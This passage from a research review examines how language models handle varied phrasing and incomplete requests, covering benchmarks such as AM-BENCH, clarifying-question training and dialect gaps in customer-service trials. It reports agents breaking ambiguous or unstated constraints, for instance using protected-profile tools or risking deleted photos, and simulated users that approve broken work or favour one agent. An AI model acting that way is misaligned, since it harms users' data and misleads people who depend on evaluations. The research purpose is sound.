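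Rewriting the customers' messages made the results worse, perhaps because it removed details that distinguish one intent from another. Rephrasing generally helped in the ReDial test, but there the models themselves rephrased the questions.

### From wording to groups of people

None of these experiments compares people of different ages, classes or dialects. The varied wordings came mostly from translation software, language models and researchers. Translating a question into Japanese and back will not produce the retired woman's story about the school play or a teenager's "storage is cooked".

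Kunievsky and Evans state that articulation sensitivity often goes together with dialect, accent or education, and suggest that developers could track it as a measure of fairness. They did not test this. Their measure shows how much phrasing affects the answers, but not who gets the worse ones. A model could be very sensitive to small changes in wording that people of every background make equally often, so that no group would get worse answers than another. Another model could have a low average sensitivity and still fail regularly on one construction, such as habitual "be", that only some people use.

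Sensitivity to wording plausibly harms some groups more than others, since people phrase things differently and models have seen much more of some varieties of English than others. Testing this would require messages from real people of known backgrounds who all want the same thing. Researchers could train a probe to detect that intent in the model's activations, using messages from one group, such as technicians, and then test it on messages from another, such as pensioners. If the probe failed on the pensioners' messages but a probe trained on those messages worked, the model would be representing the two groups' intent differently. If the first probe worked on both groups and the model still handled the pensioners' requests worse, the problem would more likely lie in how the model acts on an intent it has recognised.

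## Missing information and whether to guess or ask

A model can understand every word of a request and still not know what the person wants, because the request leaves out some information. For example, an agent that gets the teenager's request about storage has to either guess whether it can delete the photos or ask.

### Goals, context and constraints

How much a gap matters depends on what is missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goals, context and constraints. The goal is the result the person wants, such as room for new videos. Context is what the agent needs to know to achieve it, such as which phone and which cloud account to use. Constraints limit what the agent may do, as "keep every photo" does. Any of these can be missing or ambiguous. "Don't delete anything important" is an ambiguous constraint because people disagree about which photos are important.

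The researchers adapted 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, from two existing benchmarks. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones. In a file-counting task, for example, the complete instructions were to produce a precise line count. The version with an ambiguous goal called for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal named the file without specifying an output. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, each in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model's tools and manage its input. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs (48 tasks × 7 versions × 20 model-harness pairs × 3 attempts).

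| What was unclear | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

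Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. A user would probably notice this, because the agent hasn't produced what they wanted. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0, and a violated constraint is easy to miss. If an agent frees the teenager's storage by deleting photos, the phone starts recording again, and the loss goes unnoticed until someone looks for a picture.

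Judging agents only by whether they complete tasks can favour an agent that violates constraints more often. When constraints were ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its rate of completing tasks within the constraints was 12.7 points lower.

The 73.0-point drop needs careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues checked every run against the rules in the complete version, including rules the agent had never received. Nobody can follow an unstated rule unless common sense suggests it, so the 4.7 percent for missing constraints mostly shows that agents use whatever access they have. The ambiguous versions, where compliance fell by 52 points, are a fairer test, but some of them were misleading. In a scheduling task, the instructions banned clearly secret material but described the tools for reading protected profiles as resources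 for the job, so a human assistant might well have used them too.

The scoring also exaggerates failure when the goal is unclear. Agents that asked a question got no reply, so a run that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate what an answer would have achieved, the researchers replaced each of these runs with the same system's average result on the task with nothing missing. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing. Agents rarely asked about constraints, perhaps because they could carry on without an answer.

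Unclear context mostly made the agents search. They used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with complete instructions, and their success rate was still 53 percentage points lower.

The two GPT-5.6 models did best of the five when the instructions were complete and worst, on average, when they weren't. Someone relying on a benchmark with only complete instructions would therefore choose these models even for people who tend to leave things out. The older adults in the ElderBench interviews, for example, omitted a necessary detail from more than a third of their requests.

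### What researchers leave out of their questions

The gaps in AM-BENCH are artificial, because a model drafted the incomplete versions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) began with gaps that people had left themselves. For two weeks, three junior researchers in engineering and computer science put questions from their own work to a deep research agent, which searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. Whenever a report disappointed them, they reworded the question and submitted it again.

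In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. In 45 percent of the 176, the researchers had added scope, such as a period, place or population. In 37 percent they had added a precise term, and in 33 percent a preference, such as how to compare the options. Some reformulations added more than one of these. Three people can't represent users in general, and the sample includes only questions that had gone badly. But even specialists working in their own fields often lacked the right term at first, much as the older adults in the diary study did.

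Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents. A judge model scored each answer against a checklist for the original question. These are the scores on ResearchQA, the largest of the three question sets.

| | Complete question | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1% | 61.5% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
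| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.9% | 21.5% |

The columns cover partly different questions, since not every question had a scope to remove. Removing preferences usually had less effect. On the other two sets, removing all the details lowered scores by 26 to 53 percent of their original value. That condition is extreme, because only 21 percent of the real reformulations added more than one kind of information.

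Some loss is inevitable, since no agent can reliably meet a checklist for a question it hasn't seen. More worryingly, the reports gave readers little sign of the problem. The share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly. One question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42 percent. A worried parent might miss the change of subject that a doctor would spot.

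Vague wording did not always lower scores. When "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu's answer still covered both materials and scored higher than it had with the specific names. The system presumably guessed the chemicals usually used for the job.

Wen and colleagues checked whether each word in the agents' searches came from the user's question, an earlier search or a page the agent had already found. When the questions were vaguer, more of the words came from none of these, so the agents were probably guessing from assumptions learned in training, although a word with no visible source might only be a synonym. Such assumptions also help a model work out an unfamiliar slang word from its context. They are likely to work best for people who want what the writers in the training data usually wanted.

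### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about every gap would make an assistant unbearable. Decision theory offers a simple way to choose. Suppose a model's best reading of a request is right with probability *p*. A wrong guess costs the user *W* minutes, and a question costs *Q* minutes and always settles the matter. Guessing then costs (1 − *p*)*W* minutes on average, so the model should ask when

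(1 − *p*)*W* > *Q*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *Q*/*W*.

In an example with invented numbers, a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes and a question takes 1, so the model should ask whenever it is less than 95 percent sure of its reading. If it assigns that reading a 98 percent probability, it guesses, because the expected loss is only 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 minutes. But suppose the reading is right for only 70 percent of people in some group, perhaps because they use a word in another sense. They lose an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes per request, 5 more than if the model had asked.

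The model's confidence could still look accurate overall. If it interprets instructions correctly 99.5 percent of the time for 95 of every 100 users, and 70 percent of the time for the other 5, its average accuracy is about 98 percent, which matches its confidence. A developer would have to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each group of users to see the problem.

The time lost to a wrong guess or a question also varies. If a wrong guess deletes photos that would take 1,000 minutes to recover, a 2 percent risk wastes 20 minutes on average, so the model should ask even when it is 98 percent sure. But a question takes more than a minute for someone who types slowly or doesn't understand what the model is asking.

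Real questions don't always settle the matter, so researchers use a more general measure called the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it roughly as

value of a question = expected result of acting after the answer − expected result of acting now,

where the model takes the best action available to it in each case. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the question is worthless, however much it reveals about the person. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, illustrate this with two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers wouldn't help to choose between them, but asking when the traveller has to arrive would.

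### How often models ask, and when

Models differ greatly in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning a user simulated by a language model. Each model completed 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

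GPT-5.2 asked questions in half of the tasks, and Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier". Half is not obviously too often, because every task lacked some information, although some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in 3 percent of its sessions, compared with 11 percent for Claude. GPT-5.2 may have asked worse questions, or it may have been worse at these tasks.

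Results for newer models are similarly mixed. Wen and colleagues tested three research agents, including GPT-5.4. When questions had all their details removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13 to 18 percent of them and gave no sign of noticing a gap in 55 to 74 percent of its runs. When questions lacked only their scope, it asked about fewer than 2 percent of them. The other two agents almost never asked. Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and went ahead, which at least lets the reader object. Those answers usually lost more quality than answers from runs where the agent gave no sign of noticing a gap, perhaps because the agents noticed only the more serious gaps.

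Whether an AI system asks or guesses may depend more on the software around the model, called the harness, than on the model itself. In AM-BENCH, which tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, agents asked in 26.6 percent of incomplete runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. The same model could therefore check before acting in one app but not in another.

Timing also matters, because a late answer may arrive after the agent has built on a wrong guess. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came, on average, 43 and 50 percent of the way through the task. To measure the effect of such delays, Gulati and colleagues stopped the models from asking and supplied the missing information at fixed points.

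| Information supplied | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The figures come from a benchmark of short tool-use tasks and show the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. Learning the goal early was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70 percent of the way through a task, learning it no longer helped. The value of learning a missing input, such as which data source to use, declined more gradually. An agent can sometimes find an input by exploring, whereas a wrong goal affects almost everything it does.

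The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that late clarification of any kind is worse than none, but the paper's results don't support this. On programming tasks, agents succeeded more often with each kind of information than without it, even when it came 90 percent of the way through. When the goal was missing, they succeeded 71 percent of the time with late information and 46 percent without any. Agents can presumably rewrite code more easily than they can take back an email. On the office tasks, agents succeeded so rarely that timing hardly mattered. Asking about the goal early is still sensible, but the steep decline in the table is based on only 18 combinations of task and model.

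### Training a model to ask

Training a model only to give good answers does little to teach it when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, propose a training method called CIGAsk that directly rewards asking. In one example, a simulated user asks about a company's tax losses: "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The accompanying table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Before CIGAsk training, the model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. After training, the model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

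CIGAsk uses two rewards in addition to the usual one for a correct answer. One measures how useful the user's reply was. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward depends on

log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it).

If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the log probability rises by log 3, or about 1.1. A reply that only repeats the original question adds almost nothing. The copy stays frozen so that the scores don't shift as the model changes during training.

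The other reward depends on whether the model asks at all. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear question straight away.

Li and colleagues tested the method on questions about financial tables. They scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with that of the correct answer.

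| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Score (out of 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, chooses whether to ask | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

Some of the improvement does not come from asking, since training on examples raised the score a great deal but produced a model that never asked. Further training without either of the new rewards brought the score to 0.683, with the model asking for clarification on only 9 percent of ambiguous questions. The two rewards therefore account for roughly the last 0.11 points.

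Asking for clarification on 26 percent of clear questions is also annoying, because most of the model's requests would be unnecessary. About 16 percent of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous, so out of 100 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. It asked much less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions, about 6 and 9 percent of the time.

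CLEAT, the method behind the flight example, comes closer to measuring the value of information. From the same point in a conversation, it runs several continuations in which the model asks a particular question and several in which it carries on as normal. The difference in average results is the value of the question. A small additional model learns to predict that value, and the main model asks only when the prediction is above zero. CLEAT remeasures these values during training because asking becomes more useful as the model gets better at using answers and less useful as it gets better at guessing.

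With Qwen3 4B, a small model, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten of its tests. On travel planning it scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50.5 for the best alternative. It correctly identified whether a request needed clarification 84 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 for the next best. It was less good at getting all the information it needed, and on one set of requests with missing information it filled every gap in only 35 percent of cases. Li and colleagues and the CLEAT researchers both relied on simulated users, which answer patiently and have precisely defined goals.

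### Why more questions can hurt

In the CIGAsk tests, the untrained model did worse when it always asked first than when it never asked. It may have asked generic questions, as in the tax example, and then been distracted by the extra text. Asking can also use up a limited number of turns, and a model can misuse the answer and do worse than it would have without it.

People also often can't answer the questions an AI system asks. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with bug reports that lacked details a programming agent needed. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. People could typically answer questions about things they had seen, such as "Share the stack trace" (the record a program leaves when it crashes), but not questions about a program's inner workings. As the number of questions grew, the share that were answerable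 fell and the agent's success levelled off.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask fewer and better questions. They rewarded questions that were answerable, specific to the bug and likely to matter, and penalised questions that the bug report had already answered. A separate agent then tried to fix 250 bugs.

| Who asked | Questions per bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
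| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model fixed only three more of the 250 bugs than GPT-5 (1.2 percent), which is not a meaningful difference, but it asked 41 percent fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than without asking any questions. Even with that reward, simulated users could answer only about 37 percent of the trained model's questions.

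Whether a question can be answered depends on who is asked. The technician could say whether "Optimize iPhone Storage" is turned on. The retired woman might not know that her phone has such a setting, but she could read out the message on the screen. A model that asks everyone about the setting would seem careful but learn nothing from her. Likewise, the follow-up questions in the earlier pipeline for rewording older adults' messages helped only when the person could answer them.

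### Clarifying questions with real people

Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to ask for missing details and tested it with both people and simulated users. They hid between 1 and 15 details from very detailed descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for the share it recovered by asking. With a patient simulated user, the trained model recovered 78 percent of them and the original model 28 percent. When neither model could ask questions, they recovered 14 and 15 percent, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

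Seventy-six people played 456 rounds of a game in which they looked at a photograph and tried to get an image generator to reproduce it. They wrote a request, answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked, and then received an image.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
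| Gain in similarity to the photo | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity scale is hard to interpret, and both gains look small, but the trained model's gain was nearly twice as large as the other. It also asked fewer questions and took less time, which is encouraging for training on simulated users. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers. This may suit confident readers but tire people with limited English. All participants were native English speakers, and Pranav M R and colleagues didn't compare groups. The task was also unusually clear because participants could look at exactly what they wanted throughout, whereas someone who asks an assistant to sort out a phone may not have decided what they would be willing to lose.

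Li and colleagues warn that CIGAsk may behave unevenly towards people who phrase things differently, because it learns from annotators' judgements about which requests are ambiguous. An annotator who doesn't know African American English might mark "my phone be dying at noon" as ambiguous, and the model would learn to question a clear sentence. An annotator who knows only the older sense of "cooked" might not notice that the word is ambiguous.

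### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI (2025) publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI treats it as a separate risk when an assistant understands the task but still makes mistakes.

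According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent should fill in details on its own rather than ask about everything, while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. This fits fairly well with weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking. An agent can choose a folder name without asking, because the user can easily change it, but it should be much more hesitant to delete the folder. OpenAI also tells models to respect both the letter and the spirit of higher-priority instructions. If a user asks an agent to clean up the desktop, emptying it might satisfy the letter of the request but hardly its spirit.

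Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more openly on judgement. It generally favours good values and practical wisdom over strict rules, and explains the reasons for the rules it does contain. Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to find the best action, even in situations that a rule would not have anticipated. When a request is unclear, this approach lets Claude take account of differences between people that a fixed rule would miss. A rule such as "always ask before deleting a file", however, is easier to check, and it protects the retired woman's photos even if the model has misjudged what she wants.

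OpenAI's "as appropriate" also leaves much to judgement, so both companies depend on the model noticing that it might be wrong. A model that is 98 percent sure of its reading could proceed without asking and still comply with either document, even when the user is from the group for whom that reading is right only 70 percent of the time.

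## What trials with real users show about instructions as the main interface

If a model misreads a request without detecting the error, it won't request clarification, and the mistake reaches the user. Measuring how often that happens, and to whom, requires trials in which real people use a working system. Few researchers have run such trials with groups who speak differently. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct one, in which people of different ages, dialects and countries asked the same agent to do the same tasks.

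### Nine groups of customers

Participants played customers of an online shop, using tasks from τ-bench (tau-bench), a test of customer-service agents. The agent was GPT-4o, with tools to look up and change orders. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a clicky one and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size, backlit, clicky keyboard is available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. Participants chose their own words, apart from an opening line with an email address.

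The researchers picked 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and gave each person four of them. A task counted as a success only if the shop's records ended up exactly right and the agent had supplied any information the customer needed.

Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each, and the ninth, speakers of African American English (AAE) aged 55 and over, had 22. In the United States, the researchers kept only White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English (SAE) and Black people who said they mostly spoke AAE. The participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all under 35. The last column of the table, explained below, shows how badly simulated customers predicted each group's results.

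| Group | Tasks completed | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

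The agent's task completion rate was 11 percentage points lower for AAE speakers than for SAE speakers. The odds of success (successes per failure) were still about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI, how often people used it, and task difficulty.

The gap grew from 8 points among the youngest adults to nearly 19 among the oldest. But the figure for the oldest AAE speakers comes from only about 88 conversations, so it could easily be 10 points too high or too low. Among SAE speakers, success didn't fall with age. Older people who sign up for paid online studies are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, but the result still counts against the idea that age alone makes someone worse at instructing an agent.

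The differences between countries were not statistically significant. With 40 people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

### Why phrasing may not explain the gap

Because every AAE speaker in the trial was Black and every SAE speaker was White, the trial can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the two groups. It did not control for income, typing skill or familiarity with online returns.

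It's also unclear how much AAE the messages to the agent contained. Participants described their everyday speech, but many people shift towards standard English when they write to a shop, and the researchers didn't count dialect features. The two groups' messages were nearly identical on what the researchers did count. AAE speakers wrote 12.4 words per message and SAE speakers wrote 12.6, and about a fifth of each group's messages included polite words.

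Some of the failures began before the agent received a request. The task sheets were in standard English and often contained chains of conditions ("if not, you wonder if..."). A customer who skips one of these conditions can send a clear request for the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people and attributed 62 percent of the failures to the customer and 24 percent to the agent. They don't break these judgements down by group.

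The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as choosing the wrong replacement item, in 39.0 percent of AAE speakers' tasks and 25.2 percent of SAE speakers' tasks. The groups differed much less in how often the agent left out an action, added one or gave wrong information. So details were lost between the task sheet and the shop's records, but either the customer or the agent could have lost them.

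Phrasing still plausibly explains part of the gap, because GPT-4o also did worse on the ReDial questions when AAE speakers reworded them, even though the task stayed the same. A follow-up could rewrite the AAE speakers' messages in standard English, replay them to the agent and see how much of the gap disappears.

The automatic scoring adds more uncertainty. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and a newer agent, GPT-5.2. Participants rated as successful 70.6 percent of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures. The researchers take this as a sign that the check is too rigid, for instance because it rejects other reasonable solutions. But participants couldn't see the shop's records, so some may have believed an agent that wrongly said it had made the right exchange.

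### Simulated customers

Many tests of agents, including several on clarifying questions, use simulated users because they're cheap and always available, so it matters whether they resemble real people.

Seshadri and colleagues measured this with a calibration error. At each level of difficulty, they took the agent's success rate with people, *h*, and with simulated users, *s*, and ignored the sign of the difference. They then averaged over the six levels, weighting each by its share of the human conversations, *w*:

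calibration error = *w*₁|*h*₁ − *s*₁| + … + *w*₆|*h*₆ − *s*₆|

Suppose tasks have only two difficulty levels, equally common. With simulated users, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. With real people, it succeeds on 65 percent of easy tasks and 35 percent of hard ones. Both averages are 50 percent, but the calibration error is 15 points because the simulation is off by 15 points at each level.

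The error was 15.1 points for US participants as a whole. Simulated users never succeeded on the hardest tasks, but people succeeded on 30.8 percent of them. On tasks where simulated users succeeded 60 percent of the time, people succeeded 39 percent of the time.

Part of this error comes from the method. The researchers sorted the tasks by how often five simulated runs had succeeded, then used the same five runs as the simulated success rate. A task that failed all five times probably did so partly by chance, and would sometimes succeed if repeated. New runs would have given less extreme success rates, probably closer to the human results.

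The higher error for AAE speakers partly reflects their lower success rate. The simulated average was 50 percent by design, so a group that averages 39.4 percent can't have a calibration error much below 10.6 points, whatever the pattern across levels. Simulated users predicted AAE speakers' results worse, but the error of 20.3 isn't evidence of unequal treatment separate from the 11-point gap.

The simulated customers also used polite words such as "please" in 39 percent of their messages, compared with 20 percent for people, and asked questions in 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for people. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite lowered the calibration error for speakers of African American English by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. It also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty, though with only five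 runs per task, some would have moved by chance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found larger differences in behaviour between real and simulated customers. Very short messages made up 29 percent of what people wrote and 1 percent of what GPT-4o wrote when it played the customer. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and order date, while a person just asks for help with a return. People also complained more directly when something went wrong. The GPT-5.2 agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users, so the tasks were mostly easier with simulated users.

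Asking a simulator to act more like a person doesn't easily fix this. When the researchers tried it with GPT-5 mini, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resembling real users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A simulator can also have faults that the usual checks miss. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work or going easy on one agent. They then tested whether each fault lowered the scores on four published sets of measures. The best sets detected six of the ten faults, and none detected the favouritism. Some combined scores rose when the simulated users approved broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they designed those measures after seeing these gaps.

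Despite these problems, simulation can still show that one agent is far better than another. But it provides little evidence of whether an agent serves AAE speakers or pensioners as well as everyone else unless real people from those groups have also tested the agent.

### Medical advice that got lost on the way

Bean and colleagues ran the best-known trial of ordinary people using capable models, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

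When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 percent of the time, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. Neither result was better than the control group's.

Information was lost in both directions between people and models. People often left out symptoms, and in about half of a small sample of conversations, the opening message gave only part of what the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, usually along with others, but many people's final answers left out the right one. In one case, two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

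Phrasing can't explain most of the gap between 95 and 34 percent, even though it seems to have caused the failure in that pair of conversations. The models working alone were given the whole scenario, while people had to decide which parts to pass on and then which parts of the answer to believe. The participants were also describing an invented illness, and someone actually in pain may describe it better or worse. The main comparison was between people and models, so the trial doesn't show whether any group of users lost more information than another.

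The models in the trial are from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions and give a clearer final recommendation. But more medical knowledge alone would hardly have helped, since the models already had enough to identify the answer nearly every time. Bean and colleagues also tested simulated patients, who did better than the real participants, so their results did little to predict how badly people would do.

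### Who should adapt

One response is that models will soon understand whatever people type. OpenAI already wanted InstructGPT to infer what people meant, and users increasingly act as if models can. Someone who once wrote "translate this to English" can now write "to English". Šekrst and Karlić found a shift towards such implied requests. It comes partly from follow-up messages such as "try again", but among opening messages that asked for a task, the share that named the action also fell, from 67.6 percent in 2023 to 55.4 percent in 2025.

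The evidence for this view is good when the difficulty is in the wording. OpenAI's o1 lost far less performance on AAE questions than GPT-4o did, and connecting Alexa to a language model solved many of the older adults' problems with it. The evidence is weaker when the instruction leaves out information. In the AM-BENCH tests, the models that did best with complete instructions did worst, on average, with incomplete ones. A model can guess that "to English" means "translate", but it can't deduce which photos matter to a widow if she hasn't said.

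Another response is that people will learn. Anthropic comes closest to this view in its March 2026 report on long-term Claude users, though it admits that learning may not explain their success. Companies that publish prompting guides presumably also expect some people to learn from them. But the studies of Copilot and WildChat users suggest that most people's habits change little with practice. Relying on people to learn also puts the most work on those whose phrasing is furthest from the style that models handle best.

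A third group argues that typed instructions need support from the rest of the interface. Faraji (2025) points out in *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development* that typed prompts bring back difficulties that led computing to move from typed commands to graphical interfaces in the 1980s. On a screen with buttons, people can recognise what they want instead of having to know what to type. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot doesn't reject a request over a misspelt command. But a chat window, like a command line, doesn't show people what the system can do.

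Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this view in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. Google ran the study, offering US adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a real medical appointment. All participants used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some used a version with only minimal instructions. The rest used a version that led the conversation through set steps: asking about the visit and symptoms, explaining what to expect, answering questions, suggesting what to ask the doctor and writing a summary.

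Among survey respondents, 73.8 percent of those who got the guided version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0 percent of those who got the plain one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2 percent of the guided conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6 percent of the plain ones. Safety ratings were similarly high for both.

The clinicians' ratings favour the guided chatbot by design, because clinicians scored steps that only it had been told to follow. The patients' ratings don't have this bias, but they measure how prepared patients felt, not how prepared they were, and they didn't correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings. Only 59 people reported back after seeing a clinician, too few to show whether the guidance had helped during the appointment. The researchers randomised 5,960 people but analysed only 802, mostly because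 the rest never started or didn't discuss their health. They didn't collect data on education or first language.

Even so, this is a fairly direct answer to the other two positions, because a better-organised conversation helped untrained users with the same model. The improvement also came from changing instructions that users don't see, which costs far less than a new model. In a smaller study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people also preferred a chatbot that asked for context over the model it was built on.

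### Pointing at things

The woman in the diary study whose phone was "blown up so huge" could have shown the problem with one screenshot. If an assistant can see the screen, users don't have to name what they mean by "this number" or "the thing at the top". But a screenshot of a phone fault may also expose private information, such as a bank balance or someone else's messages. The person who can't rotate a screen may also not know how to take a screenshot.

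Visible controls are another way to point. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people, mostly data journalists, to reproduce maps from *The Washington Post* within 30 minutes. Each person made one map with menus and sliders, one with typed instructions to GPT-5, and one with a tool that offered both.

| | Finished | Median time | Workload (0 to 20) |
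|---|---|---|---|
| Controls only | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| Controls and typed requests | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
| Typed requests only | 9 of 18 | Over 30 min | 10.0 |

People who had both typed requests and controls made only 6 percent of their changes by typing, mainly to avoid repetitive work. When people could only type requests, the model often changed too much at once. One participant asked for symbols to be coloured by category, and the model added the colours but removed the sizes the participant had already set. With the controls, each change was small, appeared immediately and was easy to undo.

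The comparison is slightly unfair to typing because the controls belonged to a tool the same researchers had built for exactly this kind of map, while GPT-5 had to write a whole program. Nobody has built sliders for most things people ask a chatbot to do. But Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that the controls influenced how people phrased their typed requests, presumably because the labels gave them the words. Such labels could help the retired woman. If she sees a button called "Offload Unused Apps", she can ask about it without already knowing the phrase.

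A model could also generate controls to suit each request. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a system called Malleable Prompting, which turns a user's written preferences into sliders and switches. *DimSteer*'s own sliders are based on how the model's answers vary, so writers don't have to state a preference first. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), people mostly preferred interfaces a model had made for their question to ordinary chat, although plain text worked well for mathematical material and a few people liked chat because it was familiar. But a model can misjudge what someone wants and generate irrelevant controls. For *AlignUI* (2026), researchers asked people which controls they wanted for editing images, and the answers often differed from GPT-4o's choices.

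### Forms and memory

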